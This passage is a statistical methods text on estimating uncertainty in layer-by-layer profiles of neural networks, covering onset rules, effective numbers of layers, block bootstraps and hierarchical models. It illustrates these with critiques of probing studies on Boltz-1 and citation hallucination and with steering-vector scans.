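Rahimimovassagh and colleagues designed an onset rule for correlated layers and measured its error rate. They studied Boltz-1, a network that predicts the structure of proteins and the small molecules that bind to them, to find the first of its 48 layers at which a linear probe can tell which parts of a protein line the binding pocket. They sorted 534 test proteins into four groups by whether the protein's family and the shape of its pocket were familiar or novel compared with structures available before the training cut-off. Their main hypothesis was that probes would do worse on proteins novel in both respects than on those familiar in both. They also hypothesised that the onset would come later for the doubly novel proteins.

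They scored the probes by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.07 for a random one on these proteins. To set the thresholds, they permuted the labels within each protein 100 times, using the same permutations at every layer, and refitted the probes each time. The threshold at each layer is the fifth-highest of its 100 permuted scores. An uninformative layer has at most a 5/101 chance of exceeding it. The onset is the first layer in the first unbroken run of layers that score above their thresholds.

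To decide how long the run had to be, they generated synthetic proteins with a known onset and 65 layers. The noise at each layer was partly carried over from the layer below:

e(ℓ) = ρ × e(ℓ − 1) + √(1 − ρ²) × new noise.

With ρ = 0 the layers are independent, and with ρ = 0.9 neighbouring layers are strongly correlated, as in a real network. The table shows each rule's onset layer and, in brackets, a 95% interval from resampling proteins.

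| Synthetic signal | True onset | ρ = 0, run of three | ρ = 0.9, run of three | ρ = 0.9, run of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 20 (14–20) | 20 (0–21) | 20 (20–21) |
| Strong, early | 5 | 5 (5–5) | 5 (0–5) | 5 (1–5) |
| Weak | 20 | 22 (0–23) | 1 (0–22) | 20 (0–22) |
| None | none | none | none | none |

With correlated layers, the three-layer rule placed the weak signal's onset 19 layers too early, because three neighbouring layers near the input exceeded the threshold by chance. The five-layer rule gave the correct layer, but its interval spans 22 layers, so the exact match was partly luck. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues treat an onset with such a wide interval as unresolved, even when the rule returns a value.

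They fixed the run length at five based on these results, before extracting any real activations. But a few synthetic curves are not enough to establish an error rate. A rule that finds a false onset on 15% of signal-free curves would still pass a test on a single curve 85% of the time, and the three-layer rule passed such a test in the last row of the table. The permuted curves from the real network are a better test. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues compared each of the 100 curves in a group with thresholds computed from the other 99 and counted how often the rule found an onset where none existed. The last column below gives the rate that 48 independent layers would produce.

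| Required run | False onsets across the four groups | If layers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 68–71% | 91% |
| 2 layers | 22–32% | 11% |
| 3 layers | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 4 layers | 5–9% | 0.03% |
| 5 layers | 4–7% | 0.001% |
| 6 layers | 3–5% | below 0.001% |
| 7 layers | 2–4% | below 0.001% |

When layers are correlated, fewer curves cross the threshold by chance than if the layers were independent, but those that do often stay above it for several layers. The three-layer rule therefore gives false onsets more than twenty times as often as it would with independent layers, and two to three times as often as the intended 5%. The five-layer rule's false-onset rate is close to 5%, but with 100 curves per group, the 95% interval for an observed rate of 5% runs from about 2% to 11%.

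The necessary run length depends on how strongly the layers correlate, so a fixed five-layer minimum is not a general standard. Five layers is about a tenth of the depth of Boltz-1 but over 40% of the depth of a 12-layer model. Researchers can repeat the calibration on their own permuted curves, or use the threshold from the maximum statistic, which only 5% of signal-free curves exceed at any layer. This threshold needs no minimum run, but it is higher, so it detects weak signals at later layers. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also cite work on brain recordings which found that defining the onset as the first crossing biases the estimate. That work recommends change-point detection, which estimates where the curve's behaviour changes, but Rahimimovassagh and colleagues kept their threshold rule because they had committed to it in advance.

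On the real data, all four groups were above the threshold at all 48 layers. The onset was therefore layer 0 in every group and could not distinguish between them. Layer 0 is the output of the first block, so the information may already have been present in the input. In case the onsets differed, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues had generated pairs of synthetic datasets that were identical except for signal strength, to see how much a weaker signal alone could delay the onset. They would have interpreted a difference in onset as a difference in timing only if it exceeded that delay.

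The groups did differ in how well the probes worked. At layer 18, the median AUPRC was 0.230 for familiar families with novel pockets and between 0.476 and 0.601 for the other three groups. To estimate the uncertainty, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues resampled whole protein families 2,000 times, because related proteins have similar sequences and shapes. The resulting intervals were roughly twice as wide as those from resampling single proteins, which is equivalent to losing three quarters of the sample. The weakest group's deficit remained significant after correction for all 18 comparisons. To test their main hypothesis, they compared proteins familiar in both family and pocket with proteins novel in both. The difference was 0.053, with an interval from −0.096 to 0.169.

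Comparing the groups at one common layer was a sensible precaution. When each group is measured at its own peak layer, the weakest group rises from 0.230 to 0.270, while the others gain at most 0.010. The weakest group also has the widest interval, so selection bias could account for part of its larger gain.

To compare the groups by depth after all, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used a second measure, which they had defined when they had looked at only one group. It is the first layer at which a curve has made 90% of its total gain:

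ℓ₉₀ = the first ℓ with M(ℓ) ≥ M(0) + 0.9 × (max M − M(0)),

where M(ℓ) is the group's median AUPRC at layer ℓ. For probes on the features of single amino acids, this gives layer 22 for familiar families with novel pockets and layers 14, 15 and 17 for the other groups. The same group is also the latest with two other sets of features, at layers 27 and 26. That agreement is modest evidence. Even if the groups did not differ and the three sets of features were independent, one group would come last in all three in 1 of 16 studies. The sets are not independent either, because one of them combines the other two.

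Rahimimovassagh and colleagues acknowledge that they give no intervals for ℓ₉₀. The measure adjusts for the size of the gain, so two noiseless curves with the same shape have the same ℓ₉₀ even if one signal is weaker. With noise, the weaker signal can still appear to emerge later. The weakest group gains only about 0.1 in AUPRC between layer 0 and its peak, so the 90% line lies about 0.01 below the peak, where the curve is nearly flat. If noise raised the peak by 0.01, the line would rise by 0.009 and the curve could cross it many layers later. The same error would matter much less for novel families with familiar pockets, whose gain is about three times as large. The family-level bootstrap could provide intervals if each draw recomputed the four curves, their peaks and their ℓ₉₀ values.

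## One curve and no repeats: the effective number of layers and the block bootstrap

Resampling items, seeds or concepts requires a score for each of them at every layer. Often the analyst has only the curve, for example when reading someone else's paper. The curve is a few dozen numbers in a fixed order, and any estimate of uncertainty has to come from how they vary along it. One method replaces the number of layers in a textbook formula with a smaller, effective number. Another, the block bootstrap, resamples runs of neighbouring layers. Both treat the curve as a trend plus random fluctuations and assume that the fluctuations behave the same way at every depth.

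Neither method can detect an error that shifts the whole curve up or down, such as one from an unlucky choice of test items. When errors correlate at 0.9 between every pair of layers, as in several earlier examples, 90% of the noise variance comes from such shifts. A single curve is therefore a poor basis for an interval around the accuracy itself. It is more useful for questions about the curve's shape, such as whether accuracy rises with depth.

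### Five curves for five parts of a citation

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied why language models invent references. They asked models for references on 50 computer science topics and checked five fields in each reference: authors, title, year, venue (the journal or conference) and DOI (a permanent identifier). They then trained a separate linear probe for each field at each of the 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to detect from the activations whether the field was wrong. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random wrong example above a random correct one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

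The five curves have different shapes. For authors, the AUC rises from 0.892 at layer 8 to 0.935 at layer 46 and then declines. For the year, it falls from 0.830 at layer 2 to 0.790 at layer 62. For the DOI, it stays close to 0.878. To test for trends, Chen and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between layer number and AUC. The DOI has the strongest trend (ρ = 0.763, p = 3.87 × 10⁻⁷).

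That p-value comes from the standard formula for a correlation,

t = ρ × √((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²)),

with n = 32, and the other four p-values match n = 32 as well. Chen and colleagues describe the curves as covering all 64 layers, but every peak they list is at an even-numbered layer, so they probably probed every second one.

The formula's null hypothesis is that all orderings of the 32 scores are equally likely. Almost any smooth curve violates this, with or without a trend, because neighbouring scores are similar. Suppose a 32-point profile has no trend but drifts up and down, with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring points. The formula would give a significant trend at the 5% level in about half of studies of such profiles.

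A rank correlation also ignores the size of a change. The DOI curve has the highest ρ of the five, although it is one of the flattest. A significant ρ doesn't establish a steady trend either. Chen and colleagues describe the year's signal as falling monotonically after the first layers, but its reported ρ is −0.516, whereas a curve that fell at every step would have ρ = −1.

### Comparing the five curves

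Chen and colleagues compared pairs of fields with Fisher's z-test. The test converts each correlation to arctanh(ρ), whose standard error is 1/√(n − 3) for independent points, and divides the difference between the two converted values by √(2/(n − 3)). Setting n = 32 again reproduces their results, such as p = 0.793 for title against authors. The correlation for year differs from that of each of the other four fields at p < 0.001. *Assessing time series correlation significance* warns that this standard error is too small when successive points depend on one another. The test also assumes that the two correlations come from separate data, but all five curves come from the same network and share a dip at layers 6 to 10. Shared features reduce the noise in the difference between two correlations, so ignoring them may partly offset the error from treating the layers as independent.

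Chen and colleagues then used a permutation test to check whether the relation between layer and AUC is the same in all five fields. The test statistic is the variance of the five correlations, which is 0.205. They shuffled the field labels over all the individual points and recomputed the variance 10,000 times, and it never reached 0.205.

Shuffling turns each "field" into a patchwork of points from five curves at different heights, so it jumps from layer to layer and has almost no correlation with depth. Five such patchworks have an average variance of about 0.026. Five smooth curves that drift independently, with no trend and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring points, would have a variance between 0.15 and 0.2. The observed 0.205 is unremarkable by that standard, so the test may have detected only that real profiles are smoother than shuffled ones.

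Chen and colleagues also give 95% bootstrap intervals for the peak layer:

| Field | Measured peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2 | 2 to 2 |
| Authors | 46 | 44 to 46 |
| DOI | 48 | 46 to 48 |
| Title | 64 | 62 to 64 |
| Venue | 4 | 4 to 48 |

Chen and colleagues state that they used 10,000 resamples and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to break ties, but they do not state what they resampled. They cannot have resampled layers, because 32 draws with replacement from 32 layers miss any given layer (31/32)³² ≈ 36% of the time. The peak for year would then have moved away from layer 2 in more than a third of the resamples, and its interval could not be a single layer. If they resampled tokens or references, the intervals leave out the variation between topics. If they only added noise to a fixed curve, the intervals measure only the effect of that noise. They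 describe the intervals for four of the five fields as non-overlapping, but those for authors and DOI both include layer 46.

### Deriving the effective number of layers

Let the fluctuations at n layers each have variance σ², and let r(k) be the correlation between fluctuations k layers apart. The variance of their average is

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/n) × r(k)],

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. For independent layers the bracket equals 1, which leaves the familiar σ²/n. Otherwise the average is as uncertain as one from n divided by the bracket independent layers, and this is the effective number of layers.

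In the simplest model, each fluctuation is a fraction a of the previous one plus new noise, as in the synthetic proteins of the Boltz-1 study. The correlation then shrinks by the same factor at each step, so r(k) = aᵏ. If the profile is long enough to ignore the k/n term, the sum is a geometric series equal to a/(1 − a), and the bracket becomes (1 + a)/(1 − a). This gives

effective number = n × (1 − a)/(1 + a).

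With a = 0.8, 32 layers count as 32 × 0.2/1.8 ≈ 3.6 independent layers. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same formula to correlated checks over time and simplifies it to n/(2τ), where τ is the distance over which the correlation falls to about 37%. For a = 0.8, τ is about 4.5 layers.

The short formula fails when a profile is not much longer than the distance over which its layers are correlated. For 12 layers with a = 0.9, it gives an effective number of 0.6, less than one layer. The full sum gives the following values.

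| Autocorrelation a | 12 layers | 32 layers | 80 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 32 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 11.1 | 27.1 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Probing every layer instead of every second one doubles n but barely changes the effective number of layers, because neighbouring points are then closer together and more strongly correlated.

### Two series, and a series against depth

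A correlation between two profiles needs a different count. Two unrelated curves produce a large correlation by chance mainly when both drift, because a long high stretch in one can then coincide with a long high stretch in the other. The product of the two autocorrelations therefore takes the place of r(k). If a and b are the correlations between neighbouring points in the two series,

effective number = n × (1 − ab)/(1 + ab).

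*A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* uses this number in place of n in the t-test for a correlation. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) finds that when correlating two climate records, 40 years of monthly values, 480 in all, are worth about 50 or 25 independent observations, depending on the location. The formula gives about 50 when both records have an autocorrelation of 0.9, and about 25 when both have 0.95. If either record has no autocorrelation, ab = 0 and all 480 observations count.

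Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, tested such corrections on brain scans. In one example, they correlated activity in one region of a resting person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's. The true correlations should be zero, but the standard test found about 35% of the regions significant. Their own correction reduced this to 2.6%. In simulations, the standard test's false-positive rate was correct when at least one series had no autocorrelation and approached 50% when both were strongly autocorrelated.

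The simple formula with ab also did poorly, because it uses only the correlation between neighbouring points and assumes that the correlations at longer lags follow from it. Afyouni and colleagues found false-positive rates from 2% to over 7% in simulations and much higher rates on real scans. Versions that sum the products over many lags kept the rate near 5% for long series and below 5% for short ones. They are designed to test for a correlation of zero and are less suitable for an interval around a strong correlation. When the true correlation was 0.5, they overstated the standard deviation of the estimate by more than 30%.

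Testing for a trend with depth is a special case in which the second series is the layer number. For 32 evenly spaced layers, the layer number has a lag-one autocorrelation of b ≈ 0.91. The simple formula then gives 12 effective layers for a = 0.5 and 5 for a = 0.8, while summing over all lags gives 12 and 6. Using 12 and 6 in the t-test considerably changes the results for the five trends in the citation study.

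| Field | ρ | p with 32 independent layers | p if a = 0.5 | p if a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOI | 0.763 | 0.0000004 | 0.004 | 0.09 |
| Authors | 0.600 | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Title | 0.554 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Year | −0.516 | 0.003 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Venue | 0.371 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.48 |

The comparisons between fields weaken too. The smallest of the four differences involving the year is between year and venue. Fisher's test gives it a p-value of about 0.04 with 12 effective layers and 0.26 with 6.

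Chen and colleagues do not report the autocorrelation, so both columns are illustrations. Both also make the test very conservative for a curve like the one for authors, whose AUC moves by 0.04 in a clear pattern. With many test references, such a pattern could easily be reproducible, but a single curve is not enough to distinguish a reproducible bump from a chance one.

### Estimating the autocorrelation from a short curve

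The analyst has to estimate *a* from the residuals left after subtracting a fitted trend, because a trend by itself looks like autocorrelation. A perfectly straight line through 32 layers, with no noise, has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.91. Estimating *a* from the raw curve therefore counts the trend as noise and leaves too little power to detect it.

Subtracting the wrong trend causes the same problem. Many profiles rise and then level off. If a noiseless curve rises steadily over its first 16 layers and is flat over the next 16, the residuals from a straight line form a smooth arch with an autocorrelation of about 0.9. A more flexible curve would fit better, but one that is too flexible also follows the random drift and leaves residuals that look almost independent. 32 points are rarely enough to tell which trend is right, so the analyst should choose one in advance and report how much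 the result changes with another.

Even with the right trend, the estimate of a is usually too low. If we subtract a straight line, it falls short by roughly (2 + 4a)/n on average. For a = 0.8 and n = 32 this is 0.16, so the typical estimate is 0.64, and the short formula gives 7 effective layers instead of 3.6. The estimate also has a standard error of about 0.1, which by itself can change the effective number by a factor of two.

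Estimating the correlation separately at each lag does not avoid the difficulty. In *CovEsts*, which describes a software package for such estimates, Bilchouris and Olenko (2026) point out that the usual sample autocorrelations over all lags add up to −1/2 whatever the data. With a = 0.8, the true values add up to about 4, so some of the estimates must be too low, typically because of spurious negative values at long lags. An analyst who put all of them into the formula without the k/n weights would get a bracket of 1 + 2 × (−1/2) = 0 and an infinite number of effective layers.

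The usual remedy is to ignore long lags. For two of the methods they compared, Afyouni and colleagues used only lags up to a fifth of the series length, or six lags for 32 layers. For their own method, they stopped at the first lag whose correlation was not significantly different from zero. With 32 points, the threshold is about 0.35, so this rule could miss moderate correlations that continue over many layers. Their method had inflated false-positive rates for short series with strong autocorrelation. In one set of their simulations, the short series had 100 points, about three times as many as a typical layer profile.

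### A similar formula with a different purpose

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, used the same formula to measure how much a model's activations change from layer to layer. They replaced r(k) with the average similarity between the activations of layers k apart, measured with linear CKA, the comparison of overall geometry that also appeared in the study of the Platonic hypothesis. The result, which they call effective depth, equals the number of layers L if all layers are completely dissimilar and 1 if they are all the same.

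Gahtan and colleagues applied it to 16 language models, using 10,000 passages of web text. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and between 32 and 64 layers, effective depth was between 1.15 and 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that these models waste most of their layers. Their derivation of a reference value also shows why these results do not imply that a profile of such a model has only two independent points.

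Suppose that every layer adds an update of the same size that is unrelated to all earlier updates. The activations at layer m then contain m updates, of which they share ℓ with an earlier layer ℓ, and their CKA is ℓ/m. Adding ℓ/m over all earlier layers gives (m − 1)/2, and adding that over all m gives L(L − 1)/4. The bracket in the formula is therefore 1 + (L − 1)/2 = (L + 1)/2, and

effective depth = 2L/(L + 1).

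This effective number of layers is below 2 however many layers the model has, even though every layer does something entirely new. The values are low mostly because each layer adds its output to the residual stream.

Fifteen of the 16 models were below this reference, by 20% to 44%. The 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B was 24% below its reference of 1.94, which implies an effective depth of about 1.5. Comparisons with other reference values suggest that the gap arises largely because the updates of different layers resemble one another. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, was 18% above the reference. It fell below when Gahtan and colleagues rescaled every token's vector to the same length, which removes the influence of a few extremely large activations.

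They use the formula only as a summary and warn that effective depth is not a true effective sample size, because the layers of a trained model do not form a stationary sequence, one whose statistical properties are the same throughout. CKA is also a poor match for a layer profile, because it compares whole sets of activations, while the p-value of a trend depends on how one score's fluctuations around the trend correlate across layers. Two layers can have a CKA close to 1 and still differ in the one direction that a probe reads. An analyst should therefore not replace n with an effective depth of 1.5 in a test.

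### Redrawing blocks of layers

The block bootstrap avoids a formula for the correlation by keeping neighbouring layers together. In the moving-block version, which Bilchouris and Olenko describe for time series, the blocks overlap. To estimate the uncertainty of a slope in a 32-layer profile, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Fit a trend and subtract it, which leaves 32 residuals.
2. Choose a block length, such as eight layers. This gives 25 possible blocks: layers 1 to 8, 2 to 9, and so on up to 25 to 32.
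3. Draw four blocks at random with replacement and join them end to end to make 32 new residuals.
4. Add the fitted trend back and compute the slope of the new curve.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times and use the spread of the slopes as the uncertainty.

To test for a trend instead, the analyst adds the new residuals to a flat line in step 4 and counts how often the resulting slope is at least as steep as the observed one.

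Without step 1, the method would scramble the trend. A block from the top of a rising profile could land at the start of the new curve, with a sudden drop where the next block begins. The differences between early and late layers would then count as noise.

Moving blocks undersample the ends of the curve. Layer 1 belongs to one block and layer 16 to eight, so on average layer 1 appears 0.16 times in a draw and layer 16 appears 1.28 times. The circular version joins the last layer to the first, so a block can contain layers 29 to 32 followed by layers 1 to 4. Every layer then belongs to eight of 32 blocks. If the two ends of the curve differ, however, some blocks will contain an artificial jump, which is another reason to remove the trend first.

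Short blocks understate how far a curve can drift, because every join between blocks breaks the correlation between neighbours, but long blocks leave few pieces to draw. The table gives the bootstrap's approximate standard error for the average of 32 fluctuations with a = 0.8, as a share of the correct value.

| Block length | Blocks per draw | Reported standard error as a share of the true one |
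|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 32 | 31% |
| 4 layers | 8 | 52% |
| 8 layers | 4 | 61% |
| 16 layers | 2 | 59% |

No block length comes close to 100%. With blocks of eight, a nominal 95% interval would cover the true value less than 80% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from the broken joins between blocks. The rest arises because the bootstrap measures variation around the average of the observed curve, and with so few effective layers that average differs from the true one.

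Guidelines for long series are of little help here. One that Bilchouris and Olenko cite makes the block length proportional to the cube, fourth or fifth root of the series length. For 32 layers, these roots are 3.2, 2.4 and 2, and the analyst still has to choose the constant that multiplies them. Bilchouris and Olenko also advise larger blocks when correlations persist over long distances.

An alternative is to measure how far the correlation extends and make the blocks longer than that. Dahal, Abdelfattah and Rahimi (2026) did this in *Does Anchor Selection Matter in 4D Gaussian Streaming?*, which compares methods for reconstructing three-dimensional video. Image quality is similar in successive frames, so they resampled runs of frames. They used blocks of 15 frames in a scene where the correlation extended over about 6, and blocks of 50 in one where it extended over about 47. They also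 drew the same frames for every method to keep the comparison paired. For a layer profile with a = 0.8, the equivalent distance is about nine layers, so blocks longer than that would leave two or three per draw.

Machine-learning studies that resample test results generally redraw data rather than layers. For example, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) compares network designs by redrawing 50 batches of validation text. It uses an ordinary paired bootstrap because text batches, unlike layers, can be drawn separately. Because there is little experience of redrawing layers, an analyst has to rely on simulations from other fields.

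The closest simulations come from climate science, where records can also be short. *More accurate, calibrated bootstrap confidence intervals for estimating the correlation* (Ólafsdóttir and Mudelsee, 2014) estimates correlations between two series with a pairwise moving-block bootstrap, which draws the same blocks from both series to preserve the link between them and the autocorrelation of each. In its simulations, the ordinary intervals had poor coverage in small samples.

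They calibrate the interval with a second bootstrap. The analyst treats each resampled pair of series as if it were the real data, resamples it to get an interval, and checks whether that interval contains the correlation in the original data. If intervals with a nominal level of 95% contain it only 88% of the time, the analyst raises the nominal level until they contain it 95% of the time, then uses that level for the original data. In simulations, the calibrated intervals came within a few percentage points of their stated coverage with as few as 20 observations. Whether this carries over to layer profiles depends on the autocorrelation, because 20 weakly correlated months can contain more information than 32 strongly correlated layers. Calibration also has the problem of broken joins, because the second bootstrap resamples curves that the first has already cut up.

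*A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* (2019) uses a method for trends that doesn't join blocks together. This method, the autoregressive wild bootstrap, leaves every residual in its place and multiplies it by a random number. Neighbouring random numbers are correlated, so neighbouring residuals tend to keep or reverse their signs together. The method tolerates gaps, so it suits a study that probed an irregular selection of layers. The analyst still has to choose how strongly the random numbers correlate, which is much like choosing a block length.

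### Sliding one profile along another

An analyst can test whether two profiles are related by sliding one along the depth axis and counting how often the correlation is as strong as in the original position. A circular shift by five layers moves layers 1 to 5 to the end and keeps all neighbours together except at one break point.

In *Consistent Testing for Recurrent Genomic Aberrations*, Walter, Wright and Nobel (2018) analyse this method for genetic data, in which thousands of markers lie in a fixed order along the genome. They shift each tumour sample by a separate random amount and look for places where many samples are abnormal at once. They prove that the p-values become correct as the number of markers grows, if the sequence is stationary. In their illustrations, the approximation was visibly better with 50 markers than with 10, and one of their real datasets had 40,478 markers.

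A layer profile that rises with depth is not stationary, so shifting it puts its highest layers first and creates a sudden drop that no real profile has. Layer profiles are also too short. A 32-layer profile can be shifted to only 32 positions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, and most of those positions are nearly the same as their neighbours.

Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, simulated pairs of unrelated series and found that circular shifts, the block bootstrap and several other methods each exceeded a 5% false-positive rate in at least one stationary system. Their own test stayed at or below 5% in all of them. It cuts r points from each end of one series and slides this shortened series along the other, from r steps to the left to r steps to the right. If B of the 2r + 1 positions, including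 the original one, give a correlation at least as strong as the original, the test reports

u = B/(r + 1),

which the analyst reads like a p-value. The obvious formula would divide by 2r + 1, but it can produce up to twice the intended rate of false positives, since neighbouring positions are not independent. Yuan and Shou prove that the test with r + 1 is valid for any pair of independent series as long as the one being sampled at different positions is stationary.

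Reaching u = 0.05 requires r = 19, which discards 38 points of the shortened series, more than a 32-layer profile has. With r = 14, only four of the 32 layers remain for computing the correlation, and the smallest possible u is 1/15 ≈ 0.067. With an 80-layer model and r = 19, 42 layers would remain, but the correlation at the original position would have to be stronger than at all 38 shifted positions to reach u = 0.05.

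For series with a trend, Yuan and Shou suggest subtracting the trend, shifting the residuals and adding the trend back. The test is then valid if the trend is a fixed curve and the analyst has identified it correctly, which again is hard to verify on a short profile. Their test also had comparatively low power in the simulations with linear relationships.

### What resampling topics would add

Chen and colleagues have results for separate references and topics, so the citation study does not need any of these methods. They put all references on a topic into either the training set or the test set, with an 80/20 split, so the test references come from about ten topics. The topic is a natural unit to resample. The accuracy of the model's generated titles ranged from near 0% on some topics to over 90% on others, so another ten topics could give noticeably different curves.

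Resampling individual references would miss much of this variation. Before Chen and colleagues balance the classes, each topic has 240 references, 30 in each of eight citation styles. Many probably cite the same paper in different styles. If probe errors had a correlation of only 0.05 within a topic, the 2,400 test references would carry as much information as about 185 independent ones.

In a whole-curve bootstrap over the ten test topics, every draw gives a rank correlation with depth for each field, a difference between any two of these correlations, and five peak layers. The analyst can get intervals for all of these directly from the draws, without choosing a block length or estimating *a*. The analyst should pool the references in a draw before computing the AUC, because a topic on which almost every title is wrong has too few correct titles for an AUC of its own.

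Ten topics are few for a bootstrap, but five-fold cross-validation would test each of the 50 topics once, using a probe that was not trained on it. Chen and colleagues could then say whether the DOI signal strengthens with depth for new topics in computer science. The answer would still apply only to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They did repeat one experiment, which tested whether a probe trained on one field works on another, on a second model, Mistral-Small-24B, and found more transfer between fields than in Qwen.

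## Steering scans over many concepts: hierarchical models

An analyst with only one curve has little idea how much such curves normally differ. Many steering studies repeat the same scan for 20 or more concepts, which provides a sample of whole curves. A hierarchical model fits all the curves in one regression and estimates both the average profile over depth and how much concepts, seeds or models vary around it.

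### What varies in a steering scan

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) steered three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) towards 20 concepts, such as humour, hedging and constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, another language model wrote five pairs of contrasting instructions and 100 questions. Each instruction pair and question together give one difference between two sets of activations, and the steering vector at a layer is the average of these 500 differences. The researchers added the vector at one layer with a chosen strength and had the model answer 100 new questions. A language-model grader rated each answer from 0 to 100 for the concept and for coherence, and the steering score is the average of the two ratings.

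The score therefore depends on the layer, the strength, the concept, the prompts behind the vector, the test questions and the grader. When three graders rated the same answers from Gemma 3 27B, their mean ratings for the concept were 59, 48 and 40. They agreed much more closely on which settings worked best, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.94, but all three chose the same best setting for only 9 of the 20 concepts. Seeds matter less here than in most scans because the models answered without randomness. The seed affected only the automated search for a good layer and strength, which Robertson and colleagues ran three times.

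Robertson and colleagues also split the variance in direction among the 500 difference vectors into three parts. Averaged over concepts, layers and models, questions account for 0.42 of the variance, prompt pairs for 0.16 and their interaction for 0.42. Each combination of question and prompt pair occurs only once, so the interaction includes any noise. They conclude that a concept points in different directions in different contexts, and that the prompt effect is too small to matter.

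That conclusion holds for single difference vectors, but the steering vector averages over 100 questions and only five prompt pairs. The shares first need correcting, because each question's average comes from just five vectors and so retains a fifth of the interaction variance. The corrected shares are about 0.31 for questions, 0.19 for prompt pairs and 0.51 for the interaction. Dividing them by the numbers averaged, as in the formula for crossed designs, leads to a very different conclusion.

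| Source | Reported share of variance | Number averaged | Share of the uncertainty in the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt pairs | 0.16 | 5 | about 90% |
| Questions | 0.42 | 100 | about 7% |
| Interaction | 0.42 | 500 | about 3% |

Five new prompt pairs would thus change the vector far more than 100 new questions would. The split concerns only directions, so it does not show whether the new pairs would also change the steering effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that vectors built from seven types of prompt pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well. To measure how much the prompts affect a scan, a researcher would have to build several vectors for each concept from separate sets of prompt pairs and scan with each.

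Braun's study covers variation between concepts and between test questions. It uses 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, Braun built a vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 others. The effect on a question is the change in the logit difference, which is the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper from the same project, reports that steering moved this difference the wrong way on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the type of prompt. In the six least steerable datasets, the share was around half. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) had found the same pattern and traced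 some of it to whether the matching answer was labelled A or B.

The average effect can be estimated precisely even when individual effects are this unreliable. If 35% of questions move the wrong way and the effects are normally distributed, their mean is 0.39 standard deviations above zero. With 500 questions, that is more than eight standard errors. This is strong evidence that steering works on average in that dataset, but it may still fail on the next question. Braun normally steered at one layer, so the differences between datasets may also partly arise because some behaviours respond better at other layers.

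### Building the model one term at a time

Let y(c, s, ℓ) be the effect of steering concept c at layer ℓ in run s, with the strength held fixed. A model for the whole set of scans is

y(c, s, ℓ) = f(x) + g_c(x) + u(c, s) + e(c, s, ℓ),

where x is the depth of layer ℓ.

The first term, f, is the average curve over all concepts. It is a weighted sum of overlapping bump-shaped functions spread along the depth of the network, with a penalty on curvature that keeps neighbouring weights similar. A model with only this term would treat every departure from the average as noise.

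The second term, g_c, is the smooth deviation of concept c from the average curve. The weights that define it come from a normal distribution with a variance that all concepts share, and the regression estimates that variance. A simpler model would give each concept only an intercept, a constant that raises or lowers its whole curve, but that assumes all concepts peak at the same layer.

The third term, u(c, s), shifts the entire curve of one run. It accounts for effects such as an unlucky random choice of prompts for building the vector. If one seed selects the test questions for every concept, the model also needs a shift that all concepts share for that seed. If seeds change the shape of the curve, u has to be a curve instead of a single shift.

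The last term is the residual, which is what the other terms leave unexplained at each layer. Residuals can be correlated along the curve, as in the simulated proteins of the Boltz-1 study.

Both g_c and a correlated residual can produce the same slow wave in a curve. They are hard to distinguish with one run per concept. With several runs, a wave that recurs in every run comes from g_c, and one that doesn't comes from the residual. The distinction matters for a claim about one concept but less for the average curve, because either way the wave differs between concepts and averages out.

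The researcher must also decide how to handle steering strength. Reporting the best strength at every layer biases each point upward, because each point is a maximum. The alternative is to replace the curves with surfaces over depth and strength. Such a model would suit Robertson and colleagues' coarse scan of Gemma 3 27B, which used three strengths at every fifth layer. It would include an added effect for each test question, because every question appears at all settings.

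### Partial pooling

An analyst could estimate each concept's curve from its own data alone, or use the average curve for all of them. A hierarchical model does something in between, called partial pooling. For one layer, the estimate for a concept is approximately

average + w × (measured value − average), with w = τ²/(τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across concepts and s is the standard error of the measured value.

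Suppose the average effect is 40 points, τ is 10 and a concept measures 60. If s is 5, then w = 0.8 and the estimate is 56. If s is 10, then w = 0.5 and the estimate is 50. Noisier measurements are pulled more strongly toward the average across concepts. This pull also reduces the upward bias that comes from singling out the most steerable concept in a study.

Partial pooling helps most when some concepts were scanned at fewer layers than others. If a researcher scanned one concept at every layer and another at only six, the hierarchical model estimates the missing values in the second curve from the average shape and the second concept's own level.

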